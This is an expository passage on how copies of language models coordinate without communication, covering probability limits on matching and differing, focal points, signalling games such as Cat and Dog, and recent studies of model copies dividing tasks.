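A model with a good random tool must still choose the probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, every model with a tool came close to the probabilities it was told to use, but having the tool did not ensure that models chose the right ones for the game. Giving copies the whole rule is therefore safer, such as "draw a number from 0 to 1, redial if it is below 0.5, and otherwise wait".

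### Why a shared language reverses the difficulty

Disoriented robots have no common names for places, which is why the same output sent them in opposite directions in the impossibility proof.

Copies of a language model share a vocabulary, so if two copies choosing between a north door and a south door both answer "north", they choose the same door. This makes matching easy, because any rule that always gives the same answer works. Copies also cannot separate by accident, as robots with opposite axes can. They need different inputs or different coin tosses to separate.

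For a choice between two options, suppose each copy independently picks the first with probability $p$. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{match}) &= p^2 + (1-p)^2 \;\geq\; \tfrac12, \\
P(\text{split}) &= 2p(1-p) \;\leq\; \tfrac12 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The bias that makes a model's coin flips unfair therefore helps two copies match. GPT-4o's share of heads is $p = 0.85$, so two copies match 74.5% of the time and split 25.5% of the time. With the same input and independent draws, two copies can match every time but can split at most half the time.

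Copies that choose uniformly at random are more likely to pick different options when there are more to choose from. Two copies picking from 100 numbers, for example, differ 99% of the time. More options don't help if both copies always say 47.

The copies' common frame is weaker if they see the options in different orders. When Gu and colleagues asked models to pick at random from "left, right, up, down, fire", the models favoured "up". When the list began "up, down, left, right", they favoured "left" and "right", so in both cases they leaned towards the middle of the list. If each copy gets its own order, a preference for a position can send copies to different options, much as turned axes can send robots to different places. Developers can avoid this in a matching task by telling the copies to take the option that comes first alphabetically. In a splitting task, different orders can help.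 If developers shuffle two options separately for each of two copies and tell both to take the first, the copies split half the time, as they would by flipping fair coins.

Models with different weights also share part of this frame. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* tested instruction-trained models in 33 combinations of model and test condition. When the models were asked for a number from 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 in 30 of the combinations. For a number from 1 to 10, it was 7 in 28 of them. The favourites varied much more for a number from 1 to 100, although 42 was the most frequent. The six models that Jang and colleagues tested had five different favourites in that range, so different models are much less likely than copies to match when there are many options.

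## Can copies of a model match or differ on purpose in a single choice?

A model gives some answers more often than others, which helps its copies match by accident. Copies that are told the goal might do better, since they can choose an obvious answer when they have to match and avoid it when they have to differ. With two options, two copies that receive the same prompt and draw independently can still differ at most half the time, and a similar limit applies to more options and larger groups.

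### The limits for copies with the same prompt

Suppose $N$ copies each choose one of $K$ options. The model, prompt and temperature together give option $k$ a probability $p_k$, which is the same for every copy. Then

$$
P(\text{all match}) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^N \;\leq\; 1, \qquad
P(\text{all differ}) \;\leq\; \prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{K}\right).
$$

Copies of a model are certain to match if the model always picks the same option. They are most likely to differ when it picks every option with equal probability, but the chance of differing is still below 1.

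For two copies, the proof takes one line. Write $p_k = 1/K + d_k$, where $d_k$ is how far option $k$ departs from an even share. The departures add up to zero, so

$$
P(\text{match}) = \sum_k \left(\frac1K + d_k\right)^2 = \frac1K + \frac2K\sum_k d_k + \sum_k d_k^2 = \frac1K + \sum_k d_k^2 \;\geq\; \frac1K .
$$

Two copies therefore differ with probability at most $1 - 1/K$.

*Theory of Scene* proves the general limit with Maclaurin's inequality, but a more elementary argument also works. If two options have unequal probabilities, we can replace each probability with their average. Among outcomes where all the copies differ, those that use only one of the two options keep the same total probability, because the sum hasn't changed. Those that use both become more likely, because their probability depends on the product of the two probabilities, which is largest when they are equal. Evening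 out the probabilities therefore never makes the copies less likely to differ. With equal probabilities, the second copy avoids the first with probability $1 - 1/K$, the third avoids both with probability $1 - 2/K$, and so on.

With eight options, two copies can choose different options at most 87.5% of the time. Three copies can all choose different options at most 66% of the time, four at most 41% and eight at most 0.2%.

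Repeated choices make the problem worse if the options run out. Suppose two copies must collect eight objects in four rounds. They have to choose different objects every time, and the two objects they take then disappear. The chance of success is at most

$$
\frac78 \times \frac56 \times \frac34 \times \frac12 = \frac{105}{384} \approx 0.27 .
$$

The last round lowers the limit the most because only two objects remain. Changing the probabilities after each round doesn't raise the limit, as long as both copies receive the same prompt. If each copy's prompt recorded which objects that copy had taken, the prompts would differ after the first round and the limit would no longer apply.

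Matching also gets harder in larger groups unless the model is completely consistent. If a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10%, two copies match 82% of the time, but five copies all match only 59% of the time.

Role labels can remove the limit on differing by giving the copies different probabilities, $p_k$ and $q_k$. Let $o = \sum_k \min(p_k, q_k)$ be the overlap between them, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if the copies never choose the same option. *Theory of Scene* proves that

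$$
P(\text{match}) \leq o, \qquad P(\text{differ}) \leq 1 - \frac{o^2}{K}.
$$

With eight options and an overlap of 0.5, two copies can match at most 50% of the time and differ at most 97% of the time. They can be certain to differ only if the overlap is zero, which makes matching impossible. Copies that face both kinds of task must therefore use their labels when they need to differ and ignore them when they need to match.

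### The same 12 questions for models and people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested both tasks with 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour, a month or a positive number. Each question had three versions. One asked only for a valid answer, another offered a reward for giving the same answer as a second participant, and the third offered a reward for giving a different one.

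The researchers collected 50 answers from each of 16 models for every question and version, 28,800 in total. Each answer came from a separate call with no shared memory. The researchers also recruited 301 people in the United States, who each answered all 12 questions in one version and could earn a $1 bonus. All the answers date from November 2025.

The researchers measured the *agreement rate*, which is the probability that two independent draws from the answers coincide. If a model answered "Paris" 40 times and "Tokyo" 10 times, its agreement rate with a copy would be

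$$
\frac{40 \times 39 + 10 \times 9}{50 \times 49} \approx 67\%.
$$

The table gives the average agreement rates over the 12 questions.

| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Both people and models changed their answers to suit the goal. Copies matched more than twice as often as people, but when they tried to differ, they failed 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. People are not copies of each other, so pairs of different models are a fairer comparison. These pairs also matched more often than people, and when they tried to differ, they failed twice as often as people.

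The mathematical limit doesn't explain why copies failed so often. Ballestero and colleagues show that an agent choosing evenly among $n$ options matches any partner with probability $1/n$ and differs with probability $1 - 1/n$. No strategy can guarantee better odds of either outcome against every possible partner. Two copies that chose evenly among the 12 months would agree only about 8% of the time, and even less often on the other questions, which had more possible answers.

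The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Two copies of | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 57% | 77% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

Gemma 3 27B almost always repeated itself whatever the goal, which made it the best of the 16 models at matching and by far the worst at differing. Claude Sonnet 4 matched less often when it was trying to match than when it had no goal. This may be because the prompts with a reward also said "Think thoroughly before you answer", while the prompt without one did not. Adding this instruction to the prompt without a reward lowered agreement from 57% to 45% among the 14 models still available. The instruction alone may therefore explain part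 of the fall from 58% to 27% when models tried to differ. The goal of matching also had a larger effect than the rise from 58% to 72%, because the instruction was lowering agreement at the same time.

### How copies find the same answer

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people can match without talking by choosing a *focal point*, an option that stands out to all of them. For example, people who have to match on heads or tails tend to choose heads.

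The models in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment also chose focal points rather than their usual answers when the goal was to match. Without an incentive, 37% of their answers for a positive number were 7, 33% were 42 and 6% were 1. When the goal was to match, 79% were 1. When the models had to choose a letter, the most common answer changed from "a" to "e", the most frequent letter in English text.

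Models can fail to match when more than one option stands out. When they tried to match on a letter, 50% of their answers were "e" and 46% were "a". Two answers drawn at random from the whole pool would agree only about 46% of the time, even though nearly every model chose a sensible focal point.

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues studied focal points in more than 20 models. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They put each question to each model 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

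The score is the agreement rate multiplied by the number of options, so 1 means the models agreed no more often than if each had picked at random, with every option equally likely. With five options, complete agreement scores 5. The Llama and Qwen columns each pool answers from two or three related models, so they don't measure agreement between exact copies.

| City and task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
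|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The goal of matching helped people much more than it helped the models, which already agreed fairly often. When the researchers pooled seven models from three families, people clearly did better on the Nottingham questions. The models had particular trouble with four of these:

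| Options | What people mostly chose to match | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options |
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually took the first option in the list |
| 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981, 2000 | 2000 | Often chose 1979, the only prime number |
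| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy | Money | Most often chose chocolate |

Some of these habits would be harmless, or even useful, for exact copies. Taking the first option works perfectly if the copies see the list in the same order, but here they did not. Choosing the only prime number also works if every copy does it. These habits are a bigger problem when a model has to match a person. When Aharon and colleagues mixed answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with people's answers, the matching score was 0.54 lower in Amsterdam and 0.87 lower in Nottingham than for people alone.

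More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B wrote longer explanations at its higher reasoning settings but often still took the first option. Sometimes the extra reasoning produced a worse answer. When the prompt said that the model and its partner were both from Nottingham, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

A hint about what to look for worked better, but only if it suited the question. Telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham raised their score on the days question to 4.74 out of 5, because nearly all of them chose Saturday night. That hint didn't help with the question about Florida. When advised instead to choose the option most unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. They then agreed with each other, but not with the people who had chosen Florida.

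A focal point can also help agents divide things between them if they can see a difference in their positions. Aharon and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players at different places on a board each say who should get each disc. If they agree, the player they named receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. GPT-oss-120B behaved much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearest player. When it was paired with recorded human choices, the players' combined score over all the games was about 61, compared with 51 for two people. The players end up with different discs, but they only need to follow the same rule for sharing them.

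### Why copies struggle to differ

Copies can do harm by making the same choice, even when that choice is reasonable for each of them. Ballestero and colleagues give an example in which two firms use AI agents to screen the same applicants, half of whom are highly productive. Each agent can study either CVs or reference letters, which are equally informative. If the agents choose different sources, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69% if they choose the same source, because both firms then misjudge the same applicants.

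Ballestero and colleagues used another model to classify the 16 models' written reasoning. When the goal was to differ, the most common strategy was to pick an obscure answer, but many models picked the same one. September made up 30% of their answers for a month, and pentagon made up 20% of their answers for a geometric shape.

Predicting the other copy's answer does not help two copies choose differently. Suppose a copy expects its partner to say "Paris" and therefore says "Lisbon". If its partner reasons the same way, it also says "Lisbon". If both think another step ahead, they both choose the same third city. In a matching task, they would succeed however many steps ahead they both thought.

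This may be why telling a model about its partner made little difference. When the researchers changed the prompt from "another LLM" to a person using "an identical copy of you", agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points if the goal was to match and fell by 2.0 points if it was to differ. The models wrote more about choosing at random, but mostly did not manage to do it.

Raising the temperature helps copies differ when they are trying to, but it makes them worse at matching. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the highest and lowest temperatures each allowed. Even at the highest setting, the models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

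Lack of ideas was not the problem either, because most of the 14 models asked to list 100 valid answers, or every month or letter for those two categories, had little difficulty. The researchers then showed each model its own list and asked it to choose one answer at random. The table compares this method with the ordinary prompt that rewarded differing.

| Pair | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| Two copies, ordinary prompt | 26% |
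| Two copies, both choosing from their lists | 12% |
| Two different models, ordinary prompt | 8% |
| Two copies, only one choosing from its list | 4% |
| Two different models, both choosing from their lists | 3% |

Choosing from a list roughly halved the failures, but the models still did not choose evenly. If two copies chose at random from the same full list, they would agree only about 2% of the time on average over the 12 questions. Copies did as well as people when only one copy used a list, partly because their instructions then differed. A developer would have to decide which copy gets which prompt, as with a role label.

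Making the copies play different people helped less. The researchers gave them 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of real participants. The copies then behaved more like people but were still worse than people at differing. Among pairs drawn from all the models, the personas did not help with differing and made matching worse.

### Newer models and the numbers on the players

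Ballestero and colleagues tested 16 models released in 2024 and 2025. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, along with 11 open models of up to 14 billion weights. They used payoff tables with two to ten actions instead of open questions. They told each instance that its partner was running the same model, and each instance gave a probability for every action.

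The scores are relative to a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. A pair scores 0 if it does as well as in the worst equilibrium that treats both players alike, 1 for the best possible joint result and −1 for the worst. In a splitting game with two equally good options, players who each flip a fair coin score 0, players who always choose different options score 1, and players who always choose the same option score −1.

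GPT-5.6 Luna averaged at least 0.86 in the splitting games. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B, scored below −0.5. With two options, a score of −0.5 would mean that copies differed only a quarter of the time, whereas tossing coins would make them differ half the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna's result looks too high for copies with identical prompts. With two equally good options, such copies differ at most half the time, so they cannot average more than 0. But Sinishaw and colleagues ran the two instances as Player 1 and Player 2, and GPT-5.6 Luna probably used these labels to give each player a different action. In their discussion, they nevertheless describe the copies as having no player index to break the tie. The experiment therefore suggests that newer models can use labels to choose different actions, not that they can do so without labels. The open models had the same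 labels but mostly failed to use them.

Without a label, copies of newer models may still have trouble choosing differently. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's choices were very predictable even when it was instructed to choose evenly among four servers.

Sinishaw and colleagues also tested a game called the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but each prefers a different option. To match, exactly one player has to give way, so the game includes a splitting problem, as rendezvous does. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only about 0.5 to 0.6, and one small open model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored −0.88.

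The researchers tested only the open models in larger groups, which consisted of two teams of two or three agents each. When each agent had three actions instead of two, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every game, so good results with one partner may not carry over to a team.

### Random numbers that everyone can see

The *XOR game* is the simplest splitting task. Two players each choose one of two actions and receive a reward only if their choices differ. (XOR, or "exclusive or", is a logical operation that is true when its two inputs differ.)

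In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) used this game to test small neural networks trained by trial and error. Every agent ran the same network, so they had the same problem as copies of a language model. With six existing training methods, the agents never succeeded when each took its highest-scoring action, but succeeded half the time when they drew their actions at random. With three agents and three actions, random draws succeeded 22% of the time, the most that identical agents can achieve when they draw independently.

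The researchers then added a method called *Diamond Attention*. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and shares it with the others. When an agent chooses its action, its network ignores any agent with a lower number, so the agent with the highest number ignores all the others and the one with the lowest ignores none. This gives identical networks different inputs, and they learn to choose different actions based on the ranking. Both the two-agent and the three-agent teams succeeded every time.

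The agents need to see each other's numbers. An agent that draws 0.7 but can't see its partner's number can't tell which of them ranks higher, so its number is no better than a private coin toss. When Patil and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network instead of sharing numbers, success fell back to 50%, which confirmed that private noise was not enough.

Giving every agent the same number would not help either, as Zhang and colleagues showed for identical users. Each agent needs its own number and a view of the others.

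The mathematics also shows why sharing helps so much. If each of $N$ agents draws and shares a string of $k$ random bits, the chance that all the strings differ is

$$
\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{n}{2^k}\right).
$$

This is the earlier limit with $2^k$ in place of $K$. If two agents with two available actions each draw ten random bits and share them, their strings will differ 99.9% of the time, because there are 1,024 possible strings. When the strings differ, the agents can rank them and take different actions. Without sharing, they can take different actions at most 50% of the time.

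The perfect score doesn't contradict the limit on agents that cannot communicate, because these agents do communicate. Patil and colleagues say their method needs one round of broadcasting, although in places they also describe it as working without explicit communication. In the robot model, the shared number would be a light that shows a random colour and that both robots can see.

Learning to use the numbers can also be difficult. Agents trained in pairs with three actions failed completely in a team of three. With five agents and five actions, training never succeeded, partly because random choices earn a reward only 3.8% of the time, which gives the agents little to learn from. Developers of language-model agents can avoid this training by writing the rule into the prompt. For example, they could give each copy its own random number and its partner's, and tell the copy with the higher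 number to redial.

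## Do copies of a model read a signal the same way?

The robots' shared program fixes what each colour of light means. Copies of a language model have to guess what a new signal means, so the signal helps only if their guesses agree.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) describes a *convention* as a regularity that gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. Conventions tend to fail when an agent meets a partner it did not train with. Researchers therefore study *zero-shot coordination*, in which independently developed agents must cooperate the first time they meet. The agents' designers may agree beforehand on general principles, but not on how to play a particular game.

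### A light, a wall and two animals

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on nine small games of this kind. They looked most closely at *Cat and Dog*, which earlier researchers had designed for agents trained by trial and error. Alice sees a randomly chosen cat or dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can switch on a light bulb on Bob's side. Bob then guesses the animal or declines to guess. The players share all rewards.

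| Player | Action | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Turn the light on, or leave it off | 0 |
| Alice | Remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | End the game | 1 |
| Bob | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Bob | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Bob | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

The players can earn 10 with either of two codes. The light can mean "cat" when on and "dog" when off, or the reverse. If Alice uses one code and Bob uses the other, Bob always guesses wrong and they lose 10. Removing the wall needs no code and earns $-5 + 10 = 5$.

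Suppose the players' codes agree with probability $a$. Signalling then earns on average

$$
10a - 10(1-a) = 20a - 10,
$$

which is more than 5 only if $a > 3/4$. With a stranger, $a$ is about 1/2, so Alice should remove the wall. Two copies of one model could do better, because choosing a code is a matching task and copies are usually good at those.

### "Natural" codes that clash

Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partners would be independently developed. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither code was better and that removing the wall guaranteed 5. It still tried for the 10, because it reasoned that an action usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean "cat". After seeing the light, GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally meant "dog", because a light is an active warning. It did not consider declining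 to guess, and the pair lost 10.

Some models had no code. Each model faced the same situation 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy, removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess as Bob when they saw only the light.

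### What happens when a model knows its partner is a copy?

If one code is natural to a model, it should also be natural to a copy. Hayler and colleagues tested this by adding a statement to the prompt that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" with a different role in the game. A model with a consistent code could then use it safely and earn 10.

GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75% of the time, but with the new prompt it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned the light on for both animals. This is worse than picking the wrong code, because when the light is always on, Bob's guess is right half the time and earns 0 on average. Bob does best to decline and take 0.5, so the pair can average at most about 0.7 ($0.05 \times 5 + 0.95 \times 0.5$).

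Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think also became less careful. When they saw a dog, they removed the wall only about half the time, down from over 95%. As Bob, they guessed more often instead of declining. The models acted as if they had a code in common with their copies, although none existed.

A similar prompt made little difference in the open questions about cities and months, where both copies answered the same question. In Cat and Dog, the copies receive different prompts. One decides what to do when it sees a cat or a dog, and the other decides what a lit or unlit bulb means. A code works only if the answers to all four questions fit together, but each call answers one question and leaves no record for the other calls. Turning the light on may seem as sensible to a copy that sees a cat as to one that sees a dog.

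Copies of a model can nevertheless share a code, as copies of Gemini 3 Pro did. The model consistently treated "on" as "cat" in both roles, so its copies coordinated even without being told about each other. The same fixed interpretation made it coordinate poorly with other models.

### Writing the whole code at once

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that plays both roles. A model then has to answer all four questions together, as the designer of the robots' algorithm does. The table shows average scores in Cat and Dog for three ways of pairing these programs.

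| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |

A program paired with itself resembles two robots running one algorithm, and nearly every such pair succeeded. Two programs that the same model wrote separately are closer to copies that must guess each other's code. GPT-5.2's programs almost always agreed, although its copies had no consistent code when they played move by move. This supports the idea that GPT-5.2 had trouble keeping its answers consistent across separate calls. Claude Opus 4.5's programs mostly clashed. (The middle column uses only three pairs of programs per model, so small differences in it mean little.)

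Many programs sorted the options to find an obvious code. Some listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant "cat". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so "off" meant "cat". Alphabetical order also depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### Do newer models and more reasoning help?

Hayler and colleagues gave three newer models the ordinary prompt and varied how much the models reasoned before acting. The table shows how often each model removed the wall when playing Alice.

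| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 far more careful but hardly changed GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the safe option much less often than the older GPT-5.2. The smaller GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because the model more often assumed a shared convention that did not exist.

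These figures show how models treat an unknown partner, but not whether copies of GPT-5.6 Sol would understand each other's signals. If its light reliably meant one animal, its copies could do very well by signalling 90% of the time.

Unlike its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned exactly 5 as Alice in all 20 games with four partners, one of them a copy of itself, so it must have removed the wall every time. After an upgrade, copies of a model can therefore stop using a shared code and make a safer choice that earns them half as much.

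### A written rule against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers give all their agents the same short set of general principles, which they call a *coordination-friendly definition*. Under their version, an agent should avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should check whether it could swap its code for an equally good one, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. If so, it should do something else.

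In Cat and Dog, the rule worked in every game for models that played move by move. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games without the rule, but earned 5 every time with it, as did copies of GPT-5.2. A later test paired four models in all 16 combinations, and every pair earned 5 in every game. Examples of good play from other games helped much less than the rule.

The rule can also make agents too cautious. In one test, the players repeated a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so they could see whether a code worked and, if it did, keep using it. Without the rule, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast earned about 96 points and copies of GPT-5.2 about 83. With the rule, both took the safe 5 points in every round and finished with 50.

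The rule causes a different problem in splitting tasks. In a game called Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. One player has to go first, and it doesn't matter which, but the rule forbids arbitrary roles such as "player 1 goes first". With the rule, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast stopped breaking the bridge but often waited for each other, and their failure rate rose from 14% to 30%.

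Hayler and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider too much caution better than confident use of incompatible codes. They also had a program search for a better rule, and it found a single sentence that tells agents to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations by the partner. This rule worked better than the handwritten one for Grok 4.1 Fast.

Neither rule defines what the light means. The handwritten rule makes the copies avoid the light, which is the best independent developers can do without agreeing on a code.

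### Later agents that coordinate well

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, November 2026) reports a much more optimistic result. The researchers gave models up to two hours to write a program for a game, test it by playing it against itself, and revise it. The finished program then played without further calls to the model. Each model did this six times in separate sessions with differently worded prompts, and the researchers paired the resulting programs.

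They used three games:

- In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare and deliver dishes, and often only one of them can see the recipe.
- In Yokai, players look at hidden cards and move them into groups of the same colour.
- In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about them.

The table compares Claude Fable 5.1 with the best earlier method. "Separate runs" means the two players come from different sessions or training runs.

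| Game | Best earlier method, separate runs | Fable 5.1, program with itself | Fable 5.1, separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, kitchen with a recipe button | 46 | 134 | 134 |
| Overcooked V2, small kitchen with improvised signals | 7 | 174 | 172 |
| Yokai, nine cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Hanabi | 24.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

In the first three rows, separately written programs worked together almost as well as one program with itself. In Yokai, they also beat a small sample of human pairs, who averaged 5.7. In Hanabi, however, earlier methods remained better. Programs written by different models also worked well together in Overcooked V2 and Yokai, especially those by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

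The models may have known these published games from training, but this probably doesn't explain the results. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard Overcooked V2 kitchens. In two new kitchens, its separately written programs scored 66 and 77 when playing with each other, compared with 74 and 81 when each program played with a copy of itself.

### What the later agents had that the copies lacked

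Some of these games provide a signal whose meaning is already fixed. In the kitchen game with a recipe button, a cook who knows the recipe can give up 5 points to display it to the other. The cooks then need no code, much like the players in Cat and Dog when the wall is removed.

When the cooks have to improvise, they can learn from what happens after a signal. One program by Fable 5.1 starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's signals, including that they mean nothing, and updates the probability of each after deliveries. A program by GPT-6 Astra puts a marker on a counter, watches which ingredient the other cook adds to the pot, and reuses the markers that got the right response. Both programs keep a private memory throughout the game, so an agent that forgets everything after each move could not learn this way. Even an agent with memory would have nothing to learn from in a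 single game of Cat and Dog.

Repetition alone does not ensure coordination. In the ten-round game in Hayler and colleagues' study, programs averaged 96 points when paired with themselves but only 25 when paired with programs by other models. Several models' plans included learning during play, but their methods were incompatible.

Testing and revising the programs also helped. Chirra and colleagues compared the finished programs with ones the models wrote in a single attempt, as in the earlier study. In the small kitchen with improvised signals, separate programs by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 69 when written in one attempt and 155 after revision, while those by GPT-6 Astra scored 119 and 155. Even the programs GPT-6 Astra wrote in one attempt beat the best earlier training methods in nine of ten settings, so the newer models account for part of the improvement.

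Better models can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both studies. It rarely took the safe option in Cat and Dog, yet its programs coordinated well in Overcooked V2. Different instructions probably explain little, since both studies warned the program writers about incompatible conventions.

The two results are therefore compatible. Chirra and colleagues show that capable models can write programs that handle an unfamiliar partner when the game offers a clear signal or enough feedback. They did not test whether memoryless copies of GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1 would agree on what a new light means if they can use it only once.

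### Supplying the meaning

Serious Hanabi players choose their conventions deliberately. Fukushima and Puphal note that one community publishes and teaches a full system. In that community's games, cards that players chose to play failed 26 percentage points less often than expected from the literal content of the hints.

Chirra and colleagues gave models a written description of the first level of this system. They then paired the models' programs with a bot that follows the same conventions and averages 21.1 when paired with itself. With the description, Fable 5.1's score with the bot rose from 14.9 to 20.3, and GPT-6 Astra's from 12.1 to 20.0. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote separately also scored higher with each other, rising from 19.4 to 21.1.

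Shared instructions help only if each copy can follow them. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could not turn the same conventions into a working program, and the score of its separately written programs fell from 13.2 to 0.9 when it received them.

Cat and Dog needs a much simpler instruction. A developer who writes both copies' prompts can add that a lit bulb means "cat" and an unlit one means "dog". If both copies follow this instruction, they earn 10 instead of the safe 5.

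## Can copies divide work when they act repeatedly?

Two copies that pick the same task can try again, knowing that they collided. If they are deterministic and have the same prompt, trying again doesn't help, because they learn the same thing from the collision and respond in the same way.

### Two copies and two tasks

Suppose two copies must do two tasks, red and blue. In each round, both pick a task at the same time, and they complete their tasks only if they pick different ones. They can't send messages, but they see both picks after each round.

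The table shows how four rounds might go. The deterministic copies start with red and switch after every collision. The copies with private coins each toss a coin every round. The labelled copies are called Leader and Follower, and both have the rule "the Leader takes red and the Follower takes blue".

| Round | Deterministic | Private coins | Labels and a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, red | Blue, blue | Red, blue (finished) |
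| 2 | Blue, blue | Red, red | |
| 3 | Red, red | Red, blue (finished) | |
| 4 | Blue, blue | | |

A complete record of the earlier rounds doesn't help the deterministic copies choose differently. After three rounds both records read "we both picked red, then blue, then red", so the copies still have the same input and give the same output. Waiting a round before switching fails too, because both copies wait and then switch at the same time.

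With private coins, the chance that the copies are still colliding falls by half each round, as it did for the robots, so they finish within four rounds about 94% of the time. With labels and a rule, they always finish in the first round. They need both, because without a rule they may still both pick red, and without labels the rule can't determine which copy takes which task.

Memory becomes useful once two copies have taken different tasks, because each can keep its task if the same two act again, as in musical chairs.

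### Small models that switch together

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, observed this kind of lockstep in real models. Pairs of copies played ten rounds of several games, including Snowdrift, in which each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each earns 3 points, and if both choose B, neither earns anything. If they choose differently, the one who chose B earns 5 and the other earns 1.

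Without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B changed their choice after every round in 583 of 600 games of Snowdrift. In 88% of those games, the copies made the same choice each round, alternating between both choosing A and both choosing B. Both copies of Granite 3.3 8B changed their choice after every round in 526 of 599 games, and in 80% of those they made the same choice each round. Players who take turns choosing B average 3 points per round, while players who switch together average 1.5.

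Random sampling can't explain this, because a player that draws each choice independently with fixed odds switches at most half the time on average. The copies were reacting to the earlier rounds, mostly in the same way. Not every model moves in lockstep, though. The other two models in the study switched only about 35% of the time across all the games.

### Eight targets in ten steps

*Theory of Scene* introduces a test called DivvyBench, in which two copies of a model must collect eight balls from a table within ten steps. In each step both copies choose a ball at the same time, without messages. A light ball needs exactly one copy, and if both reach for it, neither gets it. A heavy ball needs both copies at once. (Two other versions of the task have the same rules, with drones surveying a grid and robots searching an apartment.)

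The researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, with extended reasoning switched off. They called one copy Leader and the other Follower, and told both copies which balls were light and which were heavy. They ran 150 episodes with only light balls, 150 with only heavy balls and 150 with four of each. A perfect pair needs four steps when all the balls are light, eight when all are heavy and six when they are mixed. An episode succeeds only if the pair collects every ball.

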